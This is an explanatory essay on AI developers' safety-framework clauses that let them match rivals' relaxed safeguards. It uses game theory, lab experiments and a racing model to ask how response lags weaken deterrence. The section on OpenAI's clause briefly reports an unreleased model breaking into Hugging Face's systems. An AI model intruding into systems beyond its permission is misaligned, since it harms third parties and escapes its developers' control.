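# Response lags and lasting leads: when a promise to match a rival's relaxed safeguards fails to deter

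## What a matching clause promises and how it is supposed to deter

A matching clause is a passage in an AI developer's published safety rules that makes the developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Companies that build the most capable models publish these rules as "safety frameworks". A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and which protections it will have in place before training or releasing a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

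Some matching clauses let a developer loosen its safeguards after a rival has dropped or skipped its own, while others require a developer to raise its safeguards to a rival's level. Unless otherwise stated, "matching clause" here means the first kind, because that is the kind that could work as a threat. A developer has less reason to relax (to weaken its safeguards or race ahead while others hold back) if it expects the others to follow. The strength of this deterrent depends on how soon they follow and how much of the developer's advantage they can take away.

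### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the revision, the company wrote that if another frontier developer put out a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

1. OpenAI first confirms, rigorously, that the risk landscape has changed.
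2. It acknowledges in public that it is making an adjustment.
3. It judges that the change adds no meaningful amount to the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), differs in details that matter for deterrence. A rival can trigger it by either developing or releasing a system that reaches one of two thresholds in an area OpenAI tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI that improves AI). "High" means that the system significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may then lower its requirements, but only in that area. It must also share information to support its claim that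 it is more careful than the rival, which it says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement, so a rival's careless release could lower the standard for an OpenAI model without any formal adjustment under the clause.

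The clause is weak as a threat because OpenAI wrote "may" in the announcement and "could" in the framework, so it did not promise to respond. Its stated reason for the clause is that a rival's unprotected system raises the danger for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Any deterrence is therefore a side effect rather than a stated aim. Fortune (2025) cited criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks.

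The clause may not survive as written. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, looked likely to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the framework and linking to the April 2025 version, which contains the clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, leaves the Preparedness Framework in use. On paper it also limits how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards, because under it OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining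 risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk.

### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic has moved from a clause that let it loosen its safeguards to clauses about raising them. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, was much more permissive. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund point out that this provision, which was in a footnote, made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

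Anthropic replaced that structure in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company says it made the change because of a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promises unconditionally only what it expects to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It now presents the more demanding measures as recommendations to the whole industry.

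Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research.

Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does. If any single competitor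 has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

Appendix A contains no permission to loosen safeguards, but the consequences for a rival that relaxes its own are much the same, because it can still lose the benefit of Anthropic's restraint. The duty to match applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model is safe, so one such competitor with poor protections is enough to end it. The duty to delay ends if a competitor closes the gap. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong protections and weaken them if others fell short, and now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

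The old reasoning also remains in "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds comparatively little to the danger other companies' systems already pose. If this argument is a major part of a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report behind the decision.

| Text | What triggers it | What the developer does | Force |
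|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Lowers its requirements in that area, staying above the rival | Permission, with conditions |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | An extreme emergency | Loosens its restrictions | Permission |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Lowers its protections and presses for regulation | Permission to lower; stated intention to press for regulation |
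| Anthropic, version 3.4, in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it can argue that risk is contained | Commitment, which lapses with the lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, safe competitors | All competitors with such models can argue that risk is contained | Matches or exceeds them, delaying if needed | Commitment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Tries to equal it | Commitment to an effort only |

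The pattern in the table is a problem for deterrence, because every clause that would punish a rival for relaxing its safeguards permits a response without requiring one. The firm commitments all reward or follow a rival's caution, and they depend on facts that outsiders can't easily verify. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

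### Two games and one set of payoffs

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two standard models of this situation. In both, two evenly matched developers can each hold back or relax their safeguards. The numbers below are invented and show what each developer gets per period for as long as the situation lasts, with developer A's number first in each cell.

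| | B holds back | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A relaxes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by relaxing and 3 by holding back. If B relaxes, A gets 1 by relaxing and 0 by holding back. Relaxing is better for A in both cases, and by symmetry for B, so both relax and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. The developer in Anthropic's account that pauses alone and falls behind is the one that gets 0.

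If a developer that relaxes alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because an accident with a poorly guarded model would hurt its own business, the table becomes a different game. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, since 3 beats 2, while relaxing is still the best reply to relaxing, since 1 beats 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, each developer needs assurance that the other will hold back, rather than a threat, and Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors offers something like that assurance.

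Which game AI developers play probably depends on the safeguard. The slowdown that OpenAI described in August 2026 fits the prisoner's dilemma badly. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and made neither step conditional on what rivals did. But much of the danger lay inside OpenAI's own research systems, and one of its models had just caused an embarrassing breach. A developer has its own reasons to prevent such accidents. The temptation to relax alone should be stronger for safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, such as filters against requests for help with weapons, because the developer benefits from relaxing them while others bear most of the risk. The 5-3-1-0 payoffs describe this harder case, where there is a temptation that a matching clause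 could deter.

### Why instant matching would deter

Suppose B has a matching clause that works instantly and without fail. B holds back as long as A does, and relaxes the moment A relaxes. A can no longer reach the cell in which it alone has relaxed. Both get 3 if A holds back and 1 if it relaxes. Relaxing first now lowers A's payoff by 2 per period, whereas without the clause it raised A's payoff by 2.

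The threat is also credible because B gains by carrying it out. Once A has relaxed its safeguards, B gets 1 by following and 0 by standing still. This helps explain why a developer might want such a clause even with no hope of deterring anyone, since the clause protects the developer from being left behind.

B's clause removes only A's temptation to move first, since B could still get 5 by doing so. For this mechanism alone to sustain mutual restraint, A needs a clause too. If both have one and both begin by holding back, neither gains by being the first to stop, as in a stag hunt.

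The published clauses fall short of this ideal even before any question of speed. A "may" leaves the rival to guess. Let $q$ be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will in fact match. By relaxing, A can then expect

$$5(1-q) + 1\cdot q = 5 - 4q,$$

which is less than the 3 it gets by holding back only if $q$ is greater than one half. On these payoffs a permission to match deters a rival that thinks B more likely than not to use it, and no other.

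OpenAI's fourth condition weakens the threat further, because a developer that stays more protective than its rival never matches completely. Suppose that B's response takes away a share $m$ of the difference between 5 and 1, where $m = 1$ is a full match. A's expected payoff becomes $5 - 4qm$, and deterrence requires $qm > 1/2$. If A thinks a response is 70 per cent likely and would be 70 per cent complete, its expected payoff is 3.04, so it still does slightly better by relaxing. The calculation assumes that A's advantage shrinks in proportion to B's loosening. That may be too simple, but the more of its safeguards B keeps, the less of A's advantage it will take away.

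OpenAI's third condition also weakens deterrence. It rules out any response that would meaningfully increase the overall risk, including some that a rival would have most reason to fear. This is good for safety, but it could tempt a developer that wants to respond to understate the risk. Williams and Freund raise this worry about Anthropic's old clause: if the company had kept its promise to pause and relied on the exception to proceed, it would have had an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not.

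### What the first mover keeps

The argument for instant matching assumes that the response comes at once and puts the two developers back on level terms, as if neither had moved first. These assumptions are easy to miss because the payoff table leaves out time. In practice there is a response lag, the time between a rival relaxing its safeguards and the matching response taking effect. OpenAI's clause has a lag built in, since the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done before it adjusts anything. During the lag, the first mover collects the payoff of 5, and it may also gain an advantage that the response cannot undo.

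The first mover's gain has three parts:

- The early gain, $E$, is what it earns over and above mutual restraint before the response takes effect. On the payoffs used here this is 2 per period.
- The carry-over gain, $K$, is the part of its advantage that remains after the rival has matched, such as a more capable model or customers who stay.
- The last part comes from the chance, $p$, that the race ends before the response arrives. In that case the first mover collects $W$, the extra value of being ahead at the finish, and the response never comes.

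Against these stands $D$, the loss from living under mutual relaxing instead of mutual restraint once the rival has matched, again 2 per period, for as long as the contest goes on. Relaxing first pays if

$$E + pW + (1-p)(K - D) > 0.$$

The zero-lag argument sets $E$, $K$ and $p$ to zero. Only $-D$ is left, and relaxing is a plain loss.

None of the three is obviously zero for AI developers. The early gain includes the resources saved by dropping safeguards, and some of these savings are large. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. A rival that skipped such measures would have that computing power and time for its own research until the others followed. If it used them to build a better model, part of the early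 gain would become carry-over gain. The chance $p$ that the race ends in the meantime matters most if there is a winner-take-all prize, a reward that goes wholly or mostly to whoever is ahead at the end, because even a small $p$ can then outweigh the other terms in the formula.

A faster response also affects the three parts differently. Halving the response lag roughly halves the early gain and lowers the chance that the race ends before the response comes. The carry-over gain may barely change, because a customer who signs a three-year contract in the first week is still bound by it when the rival releases a model with equally relaxed safeguards in the second.

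## The longest delay at which matching still deters

Suppose that the first mover keeps no advantage once the rival responds, and that no prize ends the race. The first mover then gains only during the response lag and loses afterwards. Whether relaxing its safeguards benefits it overall depends on how much of the contest's total value falls within that lag.

### The break-even point

Later payoffs weigh less than early ones, because companies prefer profits now and because the contest may end before the later payoffs arrive. The effective discount rate, $\rho$, combines the two: a payoff $t$ years away keeps a share $e^{-\rho t}$ of its weight. If the response lag is $L$ years, the share of total value that falls within it is

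$$x = \int_0^L \rho e^{-\rho t}\,dt = 1 - e^{-\rho L}.$$

On the illustrative payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a developer that relaxes against a matcher gets 5 during the lag and 1 afterwards, so its weighted average is

$$5x + 1(1-x) = 1 + 4x.$$

Holding back yields 3, so relaxing is the worse choice when $x$ is below 0.5, that is, when more than half of the value comes after the lag.

For other payoffs, let $T$ (for temptation) be what a developer gets by relaxing alone, $R$ (reward) what it gets under mutual restraint, and $P$ (punishment) what it gets when both have relaxed. Restraint pays if $Tx + P(1-x) \le R$. Solving for $L$ gives the critical lag, the longest response lag at which relaxing still does not pay:

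$$L^* = \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{T-P}{T-R}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the logarithm is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the critical lag is the time it takes future payoffs to lose half their weight. The table also shows what happens if relaxing alone becomes more tempting or mutual relaxing becomes less bad. All the payoffs are invented.

| $T$, $R$, $P$ | $\rho$ = 10% a year | $\rho$ = 100% a year | $\rho$ = 400% a year |
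|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 6.9 years | 8.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 9, 3, 1 | 2.9 years | 3.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 5, 3, 2 | 4.1 years | 4.9 months | 1.2 months |

An ordinary company might discount its future profits at roughly 10 per cent. The higher rates make sense only if the contest may soon be over. If the rate reflects only the chance of the contest ending, and not impatience, $1/\rho$ is the average time left in the contest, so 100 per cent corresponds to one year and 400 per cent to three months.

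A developer with ordinary impatience, which merely prefers profits now to profits later, would thus be deterred even by a response that took six years. To argue that matching comes too late to deter, one must also assume either that the race is short or that some of the first mover's gains persist after the rival has matched. By the same formula, matching deters on the 5-3-1 payoffs only if the contest has, on average, at least 1.44 times the lag left to run. That is 17 months for a one-year lag and a little over four months for a three-month lag.

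The formula assumes a certain and complete response. Once the probability of a match, $q$, and its completeness, $m$, come back in, deterrence requires

$$qm(1-x) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Deterrence depends on the product of certainty, completeness and speed, so a shortfall in one leaves less room for shortfalls in the others. At a discount rate of 100 per cent, reducing $q$ and $m$ to 90 per cent each shortens the critical lag from 8.3 months to 5.8.

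### How much confidence restraint needs

The critical lag answers the question for a developer that faces a known matcher. A real developer has to guess whether its rival will hold back at all. Suppose each side chooses at the start between holding back with a matching clause and relaxing at once. The delay now enters the payoff table:

| | B holds back and matches | B relaxes at once |
|---|---|---|
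| A holds back and matches | 3, 3 | 1 − x, 1 + 4x |
| A relaxes at once | 1 + 4x, 1 − x | 1, 1 |

With no lag, a matcher loses nothing even against a rival that relaxes immediately. When $x$ is between 0 and 0.5, the game is a stag hunt, because 3 is greater than $1+4x$ and 1 is greater than $1-x$. When $x$ is above 0.5, $1+4x$ is greater than 3 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Inside the stag hunt, the lag determines how much trust restraint requires. If A puts the probability that B is a matcher at $b$, holding back is the better bet when

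$$b > \frac{x}{2-3x}.$$

At a discount rate of 100 per cent a year and a lag of three and a half months, A need only think its rival at least 20 per cent likely to be a matcher for deterrence to hold. The required probability rises to about 50 per cent at six months and nearly 70 per cent at seven. Deterrence can therefore fail among nervous developers well before the lag reaches the critical 8.3 months.

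### Late observation in repeated games

The standard theory of repeated games assumes that each player sees the other's move as soon as a round ends. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) instead let news of a move arrive after a random delay that only the recipient observes.

In their simplest case, the delay is at most $K$ periods, and they divide the game into $K+1$ "threads". With monthly moves and a limit of two months, for example, January, April, July and October form one thread, February, May, August and November the second, and the remaining months the third. Players react in each thread only to what happened earlier in that thread. By April, everyone knows what everyone did in January, so each thread works like an ordinary repeated game without lag.

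Sustaining restraint requires more patience with the lag, because if a payoff one period away has weight $\delta$, the next move in the same thread has weight only $\delta^{K+1}$. In an ordinary repeated game with the 5-3-1 payoffs, the threat of permanent relaxing sustains restraint if $\delta$ is at least one half. With the lag, the condition becomes $\delta^{K+1} \ge 1/2$, which is the critical-lag formula in discrete steps instead of continuous time.

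Fudenberg and colleagues use this construction to prove that any outcome that sufficiently patient players can sustain without lags remains sustainable with bounded lags, if the players are patient enough. They obtain similar results, under stricter conditions, when delays have no upper limit and some news never arrives. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the basic result to fixed delays that differ between pairs of players, but also gives an example in which the delay shrinks a standard class of equilibria over a range of discount factors.

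Being "patient enough" is a demanding condition for AI developers, who can't choose how long the race will last. Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that a player who learns of a move knows when it took place. A developer that learns that a rival's safeguards were weak may not know whether that was last week or last year.

### When the end is in sight

A known end date creates a different difficulty. If the contest lasts exactly $H$ years and discounting is negligible, relaxing at the start against a matcher fails to pay as long as the lag is shorter than

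$$H\,\frac{R-P}{T-P},$$

which is half the contest on the 5-3-1 payoffs. But the best time to relax is one lag before the end, when no response can arrive in time. A rival that foresees this will relax slightly earlier, which gives the first developer a reason to move earlier still, and by this reasoning restraint unravels back to the first day. In strict theory any positive lag is enough to start the process.

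Game theorists have used continuous-time models to study what happens when the lag disappears. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treated continuous time as a series of discrete moves on an infinitely fine grid. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, explain that if players in games like the prisoner's dilemma also discard strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another, this approach leaves full cooperation at all times as the only equilibrium outcome. Bergin and MacLeod (1993), in *Continuous Time Repeated Games*, instead assumed that players cannot change course for a short interval, then let that interval shrink to zero. They found a very large set of equilibria, including both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Instant response therefore makes restraint possible, but whether it makes restraint inevitable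 depends on how one chooses among equilibria.

Small lags are less destructive if players ignore small gains. Friedman and Oprea, building on earlier work by Roy Radner, consider a player who cooperates to the end unless the other defects first. With a payoff of 0 for cooperating alone, this player loses at most $T + P - R$ per period of lag compared with the best possible reply, no matter when the other defects. On the 5-3-1 payoffs that is 3 per period. In a three-year contest with a lag of one month (one period), a developer that never moves first loses at most 3 points, while three years of mutual restraint are worth 108. A developer might well accept that loss rather than try to outguess its rival.

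### Reaction lags in the laboratory

Friedman and Oprea tested these ideas on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The students played 32 to 36 one-minute rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new anonymous partner each round. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other's choice almost at once. A second version divided the minute into eight subperiods, and players learned the other's choice only when a subperiod ended. In a third, they learned it only at the end of the minute, so they could not respond to it.

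The experiment used four sets of payoffs, each with 10 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone. The last three columns of the table give the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after the first 12 rounds. The critical lag comes from the formula for a contest with a known end.

| Defecting alone | Both defect | Critical lag, share of the minute | Continuous | Eight subperiods | No response possible |
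|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 60% | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 43% | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 33% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 20% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

With eight subperiods, the lag was one eighth of the minute, or 12.5 per cent. This is shorter than the critical lag in every row, yet cooperation collapsed in the last two rows. It held up best where the critical lag was longest. The formula seems to rank situations correctly but to overstate how much delay people will tolerate, as one would expect if they also worry about the end of the game and whom they are playing with.

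In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of subperiods from 2 to 60, using the payoffs in the second row. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the lag grew. It came close to the continuous level with one-second subperiods, but never began with a lag of a quarter of the minute, although the critical lag for those payoffs is 43 per cent of the minute.

The players in the continuous version behaved much like developers with matching clauses. Their median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds, about 1 per cent of the game. Almost half never saw cooperation break down, and most of the rest saw it happen once, typically in the last three seconds. Players who defected more than ten seconds before the end returned to cooperation unprompted in 82 per cent of cases.

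A few players exploited the lag by defecting for an instant and then cooperating again before the other could react. A developer could try something similar by training a model without safeguards for a few weeks and restoring them before its rival responds. A promise to match that applies only while the developer's safeguards are relaxed would not deter this. The rival has to respond even after the safeguards are restored, and for long enough to cancel the developer's gain.

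Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, removed the reaction lag. Two players each decided when to enter a market. Waiting together raised both players' earnings until 40 per cent of the game had passed, but whoever entered first gained at the other's expense. Calford's doctoral thesis (2016), which contains an earlier version of the study, explains how players could respond instantly. When one player entered, the game clock stopped for five seconds, and the other could enter at the same moment of game time. The sessions, at the University of British Columbia, involved 274 students.

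With the frozen clock, nearly everyone waited until the 40 per cent mark. When the game moved in discrete steps, nearly everyone entered immediately. The most useful comparison for response lags is between the games with a running clock, which differed only in speed. People took about half a second to react in each.

| Length of the game | Reaction lag as a share of the game | Median entry, share of the game elapsed |
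|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 2% |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | 19% |
| 280 seconds | 0.2% | 33% |
| 60 seconds, frozen clock | 0 | 39% |

The same half-second delay ruined cooperation in a ten-second game but did little harm in a game of almost five minutes. This gradual pattern contradicts strict theory, which predicts immediate entry in all three games with a running clock. A measure of trust explains the results much better. Calford computed the moment at which entering at once becomes the safer choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to wait or enter. These moments fall at 0, 20, 31 and 40 per cent of the game, close to what the students did.

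Deterrence failed in the entry game with a lag of only 5 per cent, whereas pairs in Friedman and Oprea's experiment still cooperated half the time with a lag of 12.5 per cent on one of the more favourable sets of payoffs. The tolerable delay evidently depends on what a head start is worth, and in the entry game the first player kept benefiting from it after the second had entered. Both experiments also made deterrence easier than it would be between AI developers, because players saw every move on a screen, knew the payoffs exactly and could respond with one keystroke.

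### Price-matching guarantees

Retail offers the best real case of fast matching. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price gives competitors little reason to cut theirs, because a cut will win them few customers, even though the promise looks like a bargain to shoppers. *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, 1982) is the classic statement of the argument that such practices help sellers keep prices high. A high price here corresponds to restraint, and a price cut to relaxing safeguards. The mechanism is the same, although this restraint is bad for customers.

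Almost everything about a shop's promise to match prices favours deterrence. Customers who want the lower price bring the evidence themselves, so the shop has little to investigate. It has already promised to respond, so there is no decision to wait for, and it usually matches the lower price in full. For goods that people buy often, such as petrol, very little of a seller's gain from undercutting the others carries over, because drivers who bought from it on Monday can buy elsewhere on Friday.

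Shell introduced a guarantee of this kind for holders of its customer card in Germany on 27 May 2015. In *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion*, Cabral, Duerr and colleagues (2021) found that in the following weeks petrol stations repeatedly tried to raise prices together without an explicit agreement, typically by 3 cents at around noon. They argue that these attempts did not follow the guarantee by coincidence, and test a model in which the guarantee helps sellers start colluding. The guarantee seems to have helped create restraint that was missing before, which goes further than the deterrence described so far.

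Speed may have a similar effect without any promise. Friedman and Oprea recall a computerised system from the early 1990s that let American airlines change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped the airlines keep prices high, which cost consumers up to 2 billion dollars.

A price-matching guarantee can work without matching exactly. *Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Pollak 2017) studies the German version, which lets the seller charge slightly more than the cheapest competitor. In its model, such a guarantee can still produce collusive prices if the first seller to set its price offers it and the markup stays below a threshold. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival resembles such a markup. If the analogy holds, the threat to match would remain largely intact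 as long as the remaining difference in safeguards was small.

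## Two models of AI firms that learn of each other's moves late

The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 leave out the risk of an AI disaster large enough to ruin the industry, which would end the careful developer's profits along with the careless one's. This shared risk gives each developer a reason to hold back regardless of the other's threats, and it changes how fast a matching response has to be. Drew Fudenberg, one of the economists who studied observation lags in repeated games, and Andrew Koh published two models of a contest with this shared risk in 2026. In one, a firm speeds up in secret, and in the other, a firm stops and has to wait for its rival to notice.

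### Racing past a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. The paper appeared in September, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up.

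Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing flat out). Its capability $A$ is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1. While both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits arrives at a rate of $\lambda$ per unit of time. Until then, firm $i$ earns

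$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0.$$

An extra unit of a firm's capability multiplies its profit by $e^{\alpha}$, and an extra unit of its rival's divides that profit by $e^{\beta}$. Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more if both advance. Development itself costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate $r$.

In this model, restraint means "pacing", where both firms develop at speed $g$ and stay exactly on the threshold, and relaxing means racing at speed 1. The model is more about the pace of development than about filters or security, although a developer that deploys an AI system its safeguards cannot yet contain has also passed the threshold.

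Suppose that the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. A firm that races instead of pacing adds $1-g$ to its speed. If both race, this makes the profits of each grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If only one races, its profits grow faster by $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival's progress does not eat into the gain. Whether restraint is worthwhile depends on how $\lambda$ compares with these two amounts. (If the danger rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with an "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.)

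Both cutoffs are growth rates. If racing together would make both firms' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing together, for example, the firms will keep pacing only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 20 per cent a year. Firms that care only about profit will evidently run risks that few outsiders would accept. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint is easier to sustain if firms also count the harm to others. It is also easier if safety research advances faster, because racing then adds less to a firm's speed.

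### What a secret head start does to deterrence

Real developers have internal models that the public has not seen. To capture this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag $L$ before the firm deploys them. A hidden model earns the firm nothing and adds no risk.

Suppose that both firms have been pacing and that A starts to race at time 0. B can't see the change until time $L$, because every model A deploys before then was developed while A was still pacing. At time $L$, A deploys its first model developed at the racing pace, and B notices and starts to race too. By then A has gained $L$ units of capability and B only $gL$, so A is $L(1-g)$ ahead. B cannot develop faster than A, so the gap never closes. B doesn't deploy models developed at the racing pace until time $2L$, so A's lead among deployed models grows from time $L$ to time $2L$.

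The lead $L(1-g)$ is a carry-over gain that depends on the response lag. A slower response gives the first mover more time with an advantage and a larger advantage afterwards.

Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 describes what this does to restraint:

- When $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, no lag, however short, sustains restraint. Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the threat to race is no punishment.
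- When $\lambda$ lies between the two cutoffs, restraint holds only if $L$ is no longer than a critical lag $L^*$. In this range, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- From $(1-g)\alpha$ upwards, restraint can hold at every lag. The danger outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival never responds.

Speed of response therefore matters only in the middle range. A matching clause is useless for deterrence below that range and unnecessary above it, where each firm can keep pace with whatever the other does.

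In the middle range, each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with pacing by its rival, and then races forever. This threat is credible whatever the rival may be hiding, because giving up one unit of capability would lower the logarithm of a firm's profit by $\alpha$ and save at most $\bar\lambda/(1-g)$ in accumulated risk, where $\bar\lambda$ is the highest disaster rate the race can reach. The result for the middle range assumes that $\bar\lambda$ is below $(1-g)\alpha$, so the saving is too small to justify slowing down. The result does not cover a danger that starts out mild and later climbs above that level, unless the effective hazard is high enough for the last case.

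Mutual racing is also an equilibrium with any lag and at every level of risk, so restraint is not guaranteed even where it can hold. A firm that slows down alone does not make itself safer, because its rival's models are still above the threshold.

### The critical lag in numbers

Let $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 0.5$, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their own illustrations, and keep the disaster rate constant. Three abbreviations help:

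$$k = r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda, \qquad m = r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda, \qquad P_0 = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Per unit of a firm's current profit, pacing together forever is worth $P_0$, which is 0.4 here. Racing level with a rival forever is worth $1/m$, and racing against a rival that never responds is worth $1/k$. A firm that starts racing against a rival that responds after $L$ gets

$$B(L) = \frac{1-e^{-kL}}{k} + e^{\beta(1-g)L}\,\frac{e^{-mL}}{m}.$$

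The first term covers the time before the response takes effect. The second covers everything afterwards, and the factor $e^{\beta(1-g)L}$ in it is the value of the lasting lead. Setting $B(L)$ equal to $P_0$ gives

$$L^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1/k-1/m}{1/k-P_0}.$$

This is the earlier critical-lag formula, with $T = 1/k$, $R = P_0$, $P = 1/m$ and $k$ as the effective discount rate. The figures below are computed from the paper's formula and do not appear in the paper.

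| Disaster rate $\lambda$ | Race alone, no response ($T$) | Both pace ($R$) | Both race ($P$) | Critical lag $L^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | No lag works |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | No limit |

As the disaster rate increases, the critical lag rises slowly at first and then very steeply. It is only 0.87 at a disaster rate of 0.95, but at rates of 1 or more there is no limit. Small disagreements about the disaster rate can therefore matter more than large differences in response time.

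The model measures lags in its own unit of time, which is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Converting them into years requires a real-world value for one of the rates. With $r = 3$, the unit is three years long if firms discount future profits at 100 per cent a year. A disaster rate of 0.75 per unit is then 25 per cent a year, and the critical lag of 0.27 units is about nine and a half months. If firms discount at 10 per cent a year, the unit is 30 years long, the same disaster rate is 2.5 per cent a year, and the critical lag is eight years. These lags happen to be close to the 8.3 months and 6.9 years for the 5-3-1 payoffs, but other values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$ would give different lags.

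The model also requires $r$ to exceed $\alpha-\beta$, so profits in a joint race must grow more slowly than firms discount them. A developer whose profits would double every year in such a race fits the model only if it discounts the future at more than 69 per cent a year.

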